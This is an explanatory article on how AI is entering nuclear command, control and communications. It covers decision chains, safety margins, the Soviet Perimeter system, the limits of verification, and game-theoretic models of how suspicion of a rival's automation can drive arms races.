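# AI in nuclear and strategic command: how suspicion of a rival's automation drives arms races and erodes safety margins

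## What does it mean to tie strategic systems to AI, and what is a safety margin?

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures and equipment a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, inform its leaders and carry out their orders. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in the American system, from early-warning satellites to flying command posts and ordinary phone lines. All of them serve what the Pentagon calls the "always/never" requirement, that the weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never fire by accident or without that order. These demands conflict, because making an ordered launch faster or more certain often removes an obstacle that would have stopped a mistaken one.

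A state's strategic systems are the forces, sensors, communications and planning tools it would use to fight or deter a nuclear war or another war of national survival. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is central to them. Computers have been part of these systems since the 1950s, when the American SAGE network linked early-warning stations to the centres that directed interceptor aircraft. A familiar fear about adding AI is that a machine might start a war by mistake. A less familiar one is that a state that suspects its rival of handing decisions to AI may do the same and cut back the human checks that slow it down, and the rival may then cut back further.

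What it means to tie a strategic system to AI depends largely on the kind of software. In rule-based automation, a programmer writes the rules in advance, such as "sound the alarm if the heat signal exceeds this value." In machine learning, engineers fit a statistical model to many examples, and the resulting criteria are encoded in so many numbers that nobody can read them directly. A language model is a machine-learning system that is trained on text and produces text, such as a summary of intelligence reports or a list of options.

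### From sensor to launch

The American decision chain is the best documented in public sources. Other states arrange theirs differently. In India, for instance, a political council led by the prime minister is in charge. But the jobs and their order are much the same.

The chain starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engines almost immediately after liftoff. Ground radars detect the missile later, in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of American launch authority. Software compares the signals with preset thresholds and automatically raises an alert when a signal exceeds them. Machine learning could help the software make finer distinctions. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a program under development for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed,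 shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Similar tools could compare a heat signature with those of past launches, or find unusual readings that indicate a faulty sensor. The human check at this stage is the operator who interprets the alert.

The next step is threat assessment, which determines whether this is an attack and on what. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system merges the satellite and radar data, while other software computes trajectories, likely impact points and time to impact. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI to merge more kinds of data faster and to separate real warheads from decoys. A language model could add a written summary of what intelligence agencies know about the rival's intentions. Duty teams provide the check at this step. They work at Strategic Command,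 which runs American nuclear forces, and at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, and they tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real. Their judgement takes into account information that radar can't provide, such as whether the two countries are in a crisis.

If confidence is high enough, officers convene an emergency conference. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that increasingly senior people normally join until someone brings in the president. In a massive surprise attack, the president would probably join at once. Automated systems already give the conference the readiness of every force and displays of the incoming threat. AI could draft the briefing, recommend courses of action and simulate the results of each. At this point, having several people who can disagree or ask for another look at the data protects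 against error. That protection is uncertain, because some of them may be out of reach and the president need not listen to any of them.

The American president alone decides whether to launch a nuclear attack. No law requires the president to consult anyone, and no official can veto the order. An aide carries a book of attack options that planners have prepared, and decision-assistance software in the command centres can lay out options and their consequences. The president may also ask for an option that is not in the book, or do nothing until the incoming missiles land. Planners can assemble a small new strike fairly quickly, but a large one takes more time than a crisis allows, partly because lawyers and several planning staffs review it. AI could generate and rank such options continuously, which would put pressure on that review.

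Once the president has chosen, he proves his identity with a code from a card known as the "biscuit", and the command centre sends the forces an encrypted order called an emergency action message. Software already composes these messages in moments from prepared formats. AI could route them around damaged or jammed links faster than any human operator. The human check is authentication, which confirms that the order comes from the president but not that it is wise.

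Finally, the message reaches the crews of missile silos, submarines and bombers. Electronic locks on the weapons require specific codes, and a two-person rule requires two people to agree and act together. AI could revise target lists up to the last moment and prepare firing solutions for targeting officers to approve. Full automation could replace the crews. Saltini and colleagues list a fully automated launch system among the technical means of ensuring that an authorised launch happens, which is the "always" part of the always/never requirement.

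### Approval, veto and no human at all

"Human in the loop," the standard phrase for keeping people in charge, covers more than one arrangement. The clearest way to tell these arrangements apart is by what happens if the person does nothing.

If a human must approve a launch, no launch happens when the leader hesitates or never receives the message. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a policy statement in which Congress uses the language of approval, saying that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision.

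If a human can only veto a launch, the machine proceeds unless that person intervenes. An official could truthfully say that such a system is under human supervision, but a broken phone line, a confused officer or too short a countdown would each make a launch more likely. Cortino and Murphy call command and control "autonomous" when no human is involved and the system acts on its own inputs. Saltini and colleagues describe "fail-deadly" components, which treat a loss of communications as evidence of attack and may trigger an automatic response.

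One chain can mix these arrangements. A state might let software dismiss or confirm radar tracks while an operator holds only a veto, and still require the leader's approval before anything fires. But an officer who must approve and has only ten seconds and one screen has little more influence than an officer with a veto. Human review therefore needs both the authority to question a warning or recommendation and enough time to use that authority before the state acts.

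### Influence without launch authority

A decision-support system sorts information, assesses threats or proposes options while a person formally decides. It cannot launch anything, but it can strongly influence the outcome because leaders don't see the missiles themselves. They rely on a display, a confidence level and a list of options, all of which reflect earlier choices about what to include.

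In a hypothetical case, a program marks twelve objects as probable warheads, puts the likelihood of an attack at 95 per cent and offers three responses, all of them strikes. The president still has full authority to decide. But a program with a slightly different threshold might have shown four objects and a likelihood of 60 per cent, with "wait for radar" as the first option, and the same president might have chosen differently. A program can encourage caution as easily as haste. For example, a filter that removes a false alarm before it reaches the conference prevents a dangerous conversation.

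The scope of a promise of human control matters because a promise that covers only the final decision leaves every earlier step open to automation. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), having a human in the loop has in practice meant that people verify and analyse what the systems report, deal with technical faults and make the launch decision. Since 2022, American policy has promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision, and the word "informing" extends that promise to steps well before the decision.

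Even the wider promise may not cover every risk. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points to systems next to NC3, such as conventional surveillance networks and intelligence tools, whose outputs feed into nuclear judgements. Leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they receive. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, worries that planners who come to see the software as a cure for human fallibility may let its "support" replace their own thinking. His argument rests partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

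### What a safety margin is

A safety margin is the slack that keeps an error from becoming an attack. It can be time, duplicate checks, testing before a system enters service, or the option to wait.

An intercontinental missile, for example, takes less than thirty minutes to reach the United States. Satellites detect it almost immediately and radar can confirm it about ten minutes after launch, which leaves under twenty minutes to confer, decide, authenticate and transmit. A state could gain most of those ten minutes by acting on the satellites alone, but it would give up dual phenomenology, the practice of drawing on two independent sources that rely on different physical principles.

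Requiring a second source to confirm an attack makes false alarms much rarer, provided the two sources err independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the satellites falsely show an attack on one day in a thousand, and that the radars do too. A state that relies on satellites alone would get a false warning roughly every three years. If it requires both to show an attack on the same day, independent errors would produce a false warning on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. Sunlight that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor does not affect a radar, but a program that merges both feeds before any analyst sees either can corrupt both at once. A state might therefore keep both sensors and still lose much of the safety margin they provided.

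Public accounts differ on how firm this safety margin is. Saltini and colleagues write that an American alert requires detection by at least two independent systems. In Knight-Boyle's account, a president could hear of a possible attack within minutes of launch and order a strike before data from the ground radars arrives. The two-sensor rule may well apply to what the warning system certifies without restricting the president's decision.

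Whether faster software shrinks the safety margin depends on how a state uses the time saved. If a program cuts the time for assessing a threat from four minutes to one, the state can give the president three more minutes to deliberate, or it can fire three minutes earlier.

### Launch on warning and the second strike

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. It appeals to states with missiles in fixed silos, because an attacker knows where the silos are and a state that waits may lose the missiles in them. But the state has to act on a report of an attack, before any explosion has confirmed it. Shanahan notes that a leader may have only minutes under launch on warning, while in other scenarios deliberation can last days or weeks.

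The main alternative to haste is second-strike capability, which a state has when enough of its forces would survive a first attack to retaliate, typically because they are on submarines or mobile launchers that an enemy cannot reliably find. Such a state can wait for certainty without losing its ability to respond. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* reports that the Biden administration held in 2022 that American forces can withstand an initial attack, so presidents need not rely on launching while under one. Johnson expects states to be more inclined to automate if they doubt that enough of their forces would survive.

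Those doubts can arise even when a rival intends no harm. In a security dilemma, what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe and prompts it to respond. A government might buy faster warning software only to avoid being caught by surprise. Its neighbour cannot see that motive, only that a rival can now act sooner, perhaps soon enough to strike first, so it takes precautions that alarm the first government.

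### The argument as a chain of claims

Applied to AI in strategic command, the security dilemma yields an argument with five claims.

1. A state comes to suspect that a rival has automated part of its decision chain. The suspicion may be false.
2. The state responds by automating its own chain.
3. Human review now becomes costly, because a state that pauses to check may act too late against one that does not.
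4. States cut their safety margins to avoid that cost.
5. The cuts continue until every state's margin is close to that of the fastest defector, the state that has cut its own margin furthest in order to act sooner.

Each claim can fail while the others hold. Automation inside a command bunker may be hidden so well that rivals never suspect it. A state that does suspect its rival might build more submarines or propose talks instead of copying the software. If its retaliatory forces are safe, an extra ten minutes of human review may do it no significant harm, even against a fully automated opponent. Where review does put a state at a disadvantage, its government may accept that because an accidental war would be worse. Safety margins could also shrink everywhere without converging, with each state stopping at a level that suits its own geography, forces and fear of error.

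The fifth claim is by far the strongest, and it depends on the other four. If each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about one time in three. The figure is only an illustration, but it shows how individually plausible steps can lead to a doubtful conclusion. A break in the chain would not guarantee safety, because margins that shrink partway are still dangerous, and a state may cut them for reasons unrelated to a rival's software. Johnson gives the example of an authoritarian government that fears a coup and automates its forces so that fewer officers are involved in running them.

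## What have the nuclear powers automated, and how much of it can a rival see?

How reasonable it is for a state to suspect its rival of automating part of its decision chain depends on what the nuclear powers have built and how much of it outsiders can check. Builders and operators have described a few systems in detail, officials have announced many plans, and commentators have guessed at the rest. Russia is the only nuclear power for which people with inside knowledge have described a machine that could order a nuclear launch by itself, and they disagree about whether it was ever finished.

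### The United States

The rule-based software in American warning and command centres is old and well documented, but it is harder to establish what machine learning has added. Some of the best-informed public testimony comes from ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview with two former officials. Pranay Vaddi directed arms control policy at the National Security Council, and Chris McGuire worked on Russian arms control at the State Department. Vaddi describes AI as "slowly crawling into the nuclear decision support space" and says that no American nuclear delivery system has the autonomy to attack targets without specific approval. McGuire wants more AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), above all in early warning, and thinks the slogan "no AI in NC3" is badly wrong. He would reserve the first decision to use a nuclear weapon for the president. Once a nuclear war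 has begun, he expects commanders to delegate a great deal to software, possibly including further launches.

The heads of Strategic Command talk mostly about their goals for AI. In October 2024 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, said that AI provides "decision advantage" and helps to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). He also wanted "a human decision in the loop". GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told an intelligence conference in Tampa in August 2026 that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly, in areas including command and control, "will have a profound, possibly existential advantage". Correll also said that AI will not replace humans for key decisions and that the United States is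 "not where we need to be yet" in fielding new technology, partly because programmes stall and agencies do not share their data.

Correll's examples were modest: software that detects signs of change before an analyst would, and wargaming tools that model missions quickly. Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports that much of the speech was about controlling information in wartime. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* reports that he listed NC3 modernisation and AI integration side by side at Strategic Command's symposium in Omaha the same year, so it is unclear how much of the AI is meant for NC3.

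The Pentagon's general policy on AI is much blunter. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued its AI strategy on 9 January in a six-page memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He weighs speed against risk in a single sentence, where he judges the dangers of moving too slowly to be greater than those of "imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth doesn't estimate either risk or say under what conditions imperfect alignment might be the greater danger.

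His orders follow from that judgement. New commercial models are to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and officials must report every month on how fast the flagship projects deploy. A "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not in statute. Hegseth counts rules on testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they slow experiments and fielding. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he calls such barriers "operational risks". Testing before a system enters service is part of the safety margin, so wherever this policy applies the department is giving up some margin to gain speed. There is still a case for the policy, since an old model can be less reliable than its replacement, and Hegseth does mention that the models are becoming more robust.

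It is unclear whether Hegseth's order applies to nuclear forces. The public text contains nothing about nuclear weapons, but there is also a classified annex. One flagship project covers AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another is supposed to turn deterrence from "static postures" into "dynamic pressure". Hegseth doesn't explain that phrase, and it may refer only to conventional forces. He also orders every combatant command, including Strategic Command, to pick at least three projects of its own that follow the flagship ones.

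The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, judged in War on the Rocks (2026) that integrating AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" for now. The Pentagon is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used AI for intelligence and planning in its operations in Iran. Nuclear work continues, but their example is cybersecurity for NC3, a very different task from advising a president.

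The documented American record consists of old automation, some new support tools and a broad push for speed. A Russian or Chinese analyst who read the January memo would learn that the Pentagon will accept more flaws in its AI in return for speed, but would have to guess whether the nuclear forces are an exception.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers usually call the Dead Hand, because it feared that an American strike would kill everyone who could order retaliation. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon based on interviews with Cold War planners, includes an interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been in charge of control systems for the Soviet missile force. He said he firmly believed in an American first strike from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s.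 The Americans had flying command posts that could send launch commands by radio, and in 1977, he said, Soviet engineers produced "a similar but better system".

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) gave the first detailed public description of the system. Blair, a Brookings scholar, had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials who confirmed key points. The sequence he describes runs roughly as follows.

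1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a message to a radio station in a bunker south of Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it allows the station to act on its own from then on.
2. Devices at the station check for two things, a break in communications with the General Staff and nuclear explosions in the vicinity.
3. If they register both, the apparatus composes a launch order, complete with unlock codes, and sends it through a buried low-frequency antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away.
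4. At those sites, rockets that carry transmitters record the order and launch themselves. For about thirty minutes they fly over the missile fields and broadcast it.
5. Nuclear missiles that receive the broadcast fire without any action by their local crews.

On 13 November 1984 the Soviet military rehearsed the whole sequence. A simulated war room in Leningrad sent the first message, and the Moscow station passed the order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, and the missile flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

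People are clearly still involved in the first step, since nothing happens unless the General Staff switches the system on. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was off and was for use only in a crisis. The last step involves no people. The dispute is over what happens between these steps, especially in the bunker.

Korobushin said in December 1992 that the system was in place and that a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger it, with no need for anyone to push a button. But nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that the automatic trigger, which he and his staff had designed, "was never realized". He said that his superiors approved the design but Marshal Akhromeev rejected it, evidently after becoming Chief of the General Staff in September 1984. According to Surikov,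 Korobushin was the adviser who had talked Akhromeev out of it.

Both records are summaries written from notes, not tape transcripts, so neither is strong evidence of exact wording. Korobushin brought up the Dead Hand to show that an American directive of 1980, which contemporary press accounts linked to early strikes on Soviet leaders, would have been "futile". That gave him a reason to describe the system at its most capable. Surikov had less to gain, because he was reporting that the military had rejected his own design, but he may not have known what it installed afterward.

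Other accounts put people in the bunker. Blair writes that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest was automatic. An opinion article, The Citizen's *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, gives officers a larger role. It says they check that the system is active, that contact with the leadership is lost and that a nuclear strike has occurred, and must then authorise the command rockets. That article is a weak source for such an important point. Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, describe an automated system that permits a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, which would fit either account.

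If the people in the bunker must authorise the rockets' launch, Perimeter still requires human approval, but from a few duty officers instead of the head of state. If their procedures cover only maintenance, no human decides anything after the system is activated. Blair's phrase fits both readings. All the accounts agree that the command rockets are real, but how they are triggered remains uncertain.

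Perimeter may also have made Soviet leaders more patient. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, from 2009, reports Blair's view that the system made a launch on a false warning less likely because it gave leaders some confidence that their forces could still retaliate "even if they didn't make a fast decision". Valery Yarynich, who helped to build it, reportedly also saw it as insurance against hasty decisions on unverified information. A leader who expects retaliation to follow his death can wait out an ambiguous alarm. But the system also created a new risk. The General Staff would switch it on in a crisis, when Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was higher, though he also thought nobody could say how high.

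Korobushin's account of the ordinary Soviet launch system shows a similar trade, in which machines sent the order faster and left leaders more time to decide. Satellites would detect an American attack about thirty minutes before impact, but the Soviet command treated it as confirmed only after radar had worked out the trajectories, with about fourteen minutes left. Automated links could then carry an order from Moscow to every launch site in 13 seconds, and the missiles needed about a minute to get ready. By those figures, the leadership could deliberate for ten minutes and still have almost three to spare.

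The United States dealt with the same fear differently. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s senior commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are nearly the same as Perimeter's, but in the American system an officer judged whether they were met. McGuire thinks Moscow chose automation because it doubted that its people would carry out the order. That is an American official's interpretation of Russian motives, and Korobushin's remarks about a surprise attack suggest a simpler explanation.

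### What is known of Russia today

In 1993 Blair wrote that Russia was spending heavily to modernise Perimeter and kept it on combat alert at all times. This and Korobushin's "not on" could both be true, because crews can keep equipment ready while the General Staff withholds the activating message. In 2009 Blair told ABC News that as far as he knew nothing essential had changed. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2016), a website that tracks the arsenal, provides better evidence for the hardware. It lists twelve missile divisions, eleven with combat missiles and one, at Yur'ya, with Perimeter's Sirena command rockets.

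Since then there have been hints. In November 2020 President Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control "no matter how modern and advanced" it might already be (The Moscow Times, 2020), but he was speaking about command systems in general. McGuire said in 2026 that only one country, meaning Russia, has an automated system for the launch decision. None of this shows whether the trigger could work today without an officer, or whether anyone has added machine learning. The system that Blair and Korobushin describe doesn't need machine learning, because 1970s electronics could check its short list of conditions.

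The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a Russian president keen to expand his missile forces, including the nuclear-powered underwater vehicle Poseidon and the Burevestnik missile. McGuire says American officials have long worried about accidental use of Poseidon because it has no crew. But discussions of "autonomous nuclear weapons" often confuse vehicles that steer themselves after launch with machines that decide to launch.

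### China

There is hardly any public evidence about specific Chinese systems. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are "racing to integrate AI tools" into both conventional and nuclear command. He may be right, but the official phrase he attaches to this claim, "decision advantage", is the Pentagon's. Vaddi, who until recently had access to government intelligence on the subject, calls each military's integration of AI "obviously a well-kept secret", and McGuire says Beijing is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

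The firmest public information is a statement of intent. In November 2024, China agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi notes that this statement is simpler and narrower than the 2022 American policy, which also covers the steps that inform a president's decision. China could comply fully and still let software classify radar tracks or rank targets.

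McGuire's remark that only Russia automates the decision implies that he knows of no Chinese equivalent. This is some evidence that none exists, since he worked on the question in government, but he may be unaware of a Chinese system, and he could not disclose one if he knew of it. China plausibly uses machine learning somewhere in its warning or planning systems, but nobody has shown this publicly, and claims about how much authority that software has are speculation.

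### Why a rival cannot settle it by looking

Arms control developed around objects that satellites can photograph. A missile silo takes months to dig and leaves a pit, a road and a fence. Submarines have a fixed number of launch tubes and must come into port. When Washington and Moscow first limited their strategic missiles in 1972, each relied on its own satellites to check the other, and both promised not to conceal launchers deliberately. The method still works, even for outsiders without classified information. In 2021 independent researchers used commercial satellite images to find more than two hundred new silos in China's deserts. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces reported in March 2025 that Russia seemed to be down to three early-warning satellites.

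Those researchers could not have found out what Chinese or Russian software does with a warning. In a hypothetical bunker, a program assesses incoming tracks and prompts an officer to confirm. If no answer comes within ninety seconds, the program could be designed to hold, so that the officer's approval is required, or to proceed, which leaves the officer only a veto. The building and equipment would be the same in either case, so a satellite image could not show which design was in use.

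Even a full rehearsal may reveal little to a rival. On 13 November 1984, the Soviet military fired two missiles forty minutes apart. American intelligence tracked both but did not know that the first had ordered the second to launch, so the test seemed unremarkable. Blair's explanation, which came from human sources, appeared almost nine years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Such sources are slow to emerge and nervous about talking. ABC News reported that Yarynich was still worried in 2009 that his openness had put him at risk.

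Software also changes faster than any inspection regime could follow. A government needs years and factories to build a hundred more missiles, but Perimeter, on Blair's account, goes from dormant to autonomous with one message. Hegseth wants American forces to receive new models within a month of release, so an observer who learned in March how a system behaved would know little about it by June. Inspectors who read the code could not be sure that the same code was running the next day. And no government would willingly let them read it, because anyone who understands a warning program also has a good idea of how to fool it. Vaddi mentions the fear that an adversary could plant fake information in the decision process.

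A state may hide its automation to protect the system from attack or to avoid an argument about its pledges. It may also hint at automation it doesn't have, to discourage a strike on its leaders or impress a rival. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Kremlin wants larger stockpiles to make its threat to the West look more convincing, which suggests it might willingly exaggerate its automation too. Commanders who want money also have a motive to describe a technology as a matter of survival. Correll's "existential advantage" may be his honest view, but a foreign intelligence officer cannot tell how much of it was aimed at Congress.

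Governments don't always become suspicious when they can't see what a rival has automated. In 1984 American analysts watched the Soviet Union rehearse an automated launch order and apparently saw nothing to worry about. The effect may well be different today, because nobody races against a system they haven't imagined, and every defence ministry is now familiar with the idea of a machine in the launch chain. McGuire recalls that when he proposed in 2021 that the United States should rule out AI for nuclear decisions, defence officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would do such a thing. Five years later, he says, people think about the risk every day. A government that has the idea in mind but can't check whether a rival has acted on it has to judge by the rival's speeches, budgets and general reputation.

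### Two readings of the same adoption

Sceptics accept that militaries are adopting AI very widely but deny that this extends to launch decisions. Scharre and Depp's "back seat" is part of their case. They also argue that automating the final step would gain a nuclear state little. McGuire argues that leaving the first decision to the president takes a few very stressful minutes, that the United States has planned at length for the loss of its leaders, and that removing the human would add "substantial risk for minimal benefit". Vaddi adds that using nuclear weapons is a political act, and that governments could have fed a war plan into a computer long ago if the plan were all that mattered. Very different leaders have also shared a strong wish not to use these weapons, which makes them unlikely to hand the choice to anything they can't control.

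Kimball worries mostly about tools that shape what leaders see, shorten the time they have to decide and hand them ready-made lists of options. McGuire expects these tools to spread through NC3 and welcomes them. The two could agree on where the software is used and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. The readings do conflict over the pace of adoption and over whether support tools will remain limited to support.

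The evidence on American launch decisions favours the sceptics. Their witnesses worked inside the system, the policy on human control is public, and no one has identified a programme that contradicts it. The evidence on supporting tools is more mixed, since Strategic Command's leaders want more of them and Hegseth has weakened the general rules that would slow their adoption. For Russia and China, the sceptics largely infer their case from what would be sensible, but with Perimeter a nuclear power has at least designed, and may have built, a system that sceptics think no sensible government would want.

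Much of the news about military AI, such as the Pentagon giving chatbots to three million staff or a speech about decision advantage, fits both pictures. Contracts and budget lines for machine learning in attack assessment or in generating strike options would be more telling than those for network security and paperwork. So would a waiver from the Barrier Removal Board that let a warning system enter service with less testing. Exercises could also show whether human review was shrinking. It would be if duty teams had four minutes to assess an alert in one year and two minutes a few years later, with fewer officers on shift, whatever the official policy was. If the teams had as much time or more after the software arrived, the sceptics would be right about more than the launch decision. American budgets and oversight hearings might reveal some of this. For Russia and China, outsiders would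 probably have to wait for an insider to disclose it, as Yarynich did.

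## How can a suspicion turn into an arms race?

A government that suspects a rival of automating its nuclear command must decide whether to automate too or respond in another way, if at all. The sensible choice depends on the downsides of automation, what the government could gain if only it automated, and what it could lose if only its rival did. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of this decision, and suspicion matters in only one of them.

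### Two payoff tables

Suppose two states must each decide whether to arm, without seeing the other's choice. Arming can mean building a weapon or handing part of the decision chain to software. If only one state arms, it gains an edge worth 0.1 and the other loses 1. Arming also subtracts an amount from a state's payoff to account for money, the added risk of an accident and any political trouble. All the numbers are invented. Each cell of the table gives the payoff to the state choosing the row, and the rival faces the same table.

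In the first table, arming costs 0.05.

| | Rival arms | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| State arms | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| State holds back | −1 | 0 |

The state does better by arming, whether or not its rival arms. The rival reasons the same way, so both arm and each ends up with −0.05, although each could have had 0 if neither had armed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Suspicion plays no role in it, because the state would arm even with proof that its rival was unarmed.

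In the second table, everything is the same except that arming costs 0.4.

| | Rival arms | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| State arms | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| State holds back | −1 | 0 |

The state now does best by matching its rival, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but may each be tempted to chase a hare instead. If the state thinks its rival will arm with probability p, holding back is worth −p on average, while arming is worth −0.4p − 0.3(1 − p). Arming is the better choice when p is above one third. An intelligence report that raises the state's estimate from 30 to 40 per cent would therefore make it arm, even if the report is wrong and the rival has done nothing.

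### Fear of the other side's fear

Both states in the second table want the same outcome, so it is not obvious why either would come to expect the worst. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for RAND, asked whether fear of attack could multiply between two rational people who understand their situation. His example was a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think the other is about to, or may think the other expects to be shot.

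Schelling's answer was no for the simplest version of the problem. In *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a chapter of his 1960 book, each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A lone attacker gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. Each side also has some probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness, a mistake or an accident, and both sides know these probabilities.

If each probability is 20 per cent, choosing peace is worth 0.64 to each side and attacking only 0.4, so both choose peace, and each can see that the other will. If each probability is 80 per cent, peace is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Below 50 per cent, fear adds nothing to the original risk, but above it war is certain. One dangerous side is enough to cause war, because its rival will attack in self-defence and the dangerous side will expect that. Small risks can also add up over a long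 rivalry. If each side had a 2 per cent chance of a mad or accidental attack at every turn, the cumulative chance for each would pass 50 per cent within 35 turns, and whoever moved first would attack at once.

Schelling did find a multiplier in other versions. If the homeowner's chance of shooting rises with his nervousness, the burglar notices and becomes more nervous too, which frightens the homeowner further. Schelling also built a model in which imperfect warning systems can give false alarms. Each side knows that the other may attack by mistake and becomes more ready to attack, so fear spreads there too. He concluded from the simplest version that a state can gain by making it harder for itself to launch a surprise attack, or even by paying for a better alarm for its enemy, because an enemy that cannot be surprised has less reason to strike first.

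### How a few hardliners can make everyone arm

Unlike Schelling's players, governments usually don't know each other's payoffs. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that this ignorance is enough to make each side's fear increase the other's, even when both are perfectly rational.

In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. A government loses d if only its rival has the weapon and gains µ if only it does. Each government has its own cost of building, c, which only it knows. The cost can include anything that makes a leader more or less willing to arm, such as prestige, conscience or a powerful constituency. Each government knows how likely the various costs are for its rival, and it can infer nothing about the rival's cost from its own.

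A government with c below µ is a hardliner, which arms whatever it expects of its rival. For hardliners the game is the first table. For everyone else it is the second, because Baliga and Sjöström assume that no cost is as high as d. A government that expects its rival to arm with probability p will arm if its own cost is no higher than

(1 − p)µ + p·d.

Suppose that µ is 0.1 and d is 1, as in the tables, and that the cost c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.9. Hardliners then make up 11 per cent of possible governments, so a government must expect its rival to arm with a probability of at least 11 per cent. By the formula, any government with a cost up to 0.2 should then arm as well. But 22 per cent of possible governments have costs that low, which raises the chance of facing an armed rival to 22 per cent, and governments with costs up to 0.3 should therefore arm. Repeating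 this reasoning eventually leads to the conclusion that every government should arm.

The next table compares this with a case in which costs range from 0 to 1.5. "Cutoff" is the highest cost at which a government arms.

| Step in the reasoning | Costs 0 to 0.9: cutoff | Share that arms | Costs 0 to 1.5: cutoff | Share that arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hardliners only) | 0.10 | 11% | 0.10 | 7% |
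| 2 | 0.20 | 22% | 0.16 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.20 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 44% | 0.22 | 15% |
| End | 0.90 | 100% | 0.25 | 17% |

Planners go through all these steps in their heads before anyone has built anything. In the first case, 89 per cent of governments would prefer that neither side armed, yet all of them arm. In the second case, the process stalls because governments' costs are spread over a wider range, so each rise in the cutoff brings in fewer new governments and adds less to everyone's fear. The cutoff settles at 0.25. Fear still leads more governments to arm, since 17 per cent do so when only 7 per cent are hardliners.

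In the second case, a third of the governments have costs above d and would not arm even against an armed rival. The original model does not allow for such governments. *Arms Races and War*, a doctoral thesis (Balsgaard 2016), does, and its formula gives the same cutoff.

Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for a universal race the multiplier condition. It holds when F(c)·d is at least c at every level of cost, where F(c) is the share of possible governments with a cost below c. With d equal to 1, at least 30 per cent of governments must have costs below 0.3, at least 60 per cent below 0.6, and so on. If the condition holds, the only possible outcome is that everyone arms.

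The number of hardliners hardly matters, because the gain µ does not appear in the condition. There must be some, but cutting their share from 11 per cent to 1 per cent would only add steps to the reasoning. The race depends on there being governments that are almost hardliners and others that are slightly more reluctant, with no large gap between them.

If governments with low costs are scarce enough, the condition fails and the outcome can depend on what each government initially expects the other to do. Suppose costs still run from 0 to 0.9 but cluster towards the top, so that F(c) is (c/0.9)². About 1 per cent of governments are then hardliners, and if each government begins by worrying only about them, fewer than 2 per cent arm. But a scare can be self-fulfilling if it makes each government more than about 76 per cent sure that the other will arm, because each further step of reasoning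 then raises the share expected to arm until everyone does.

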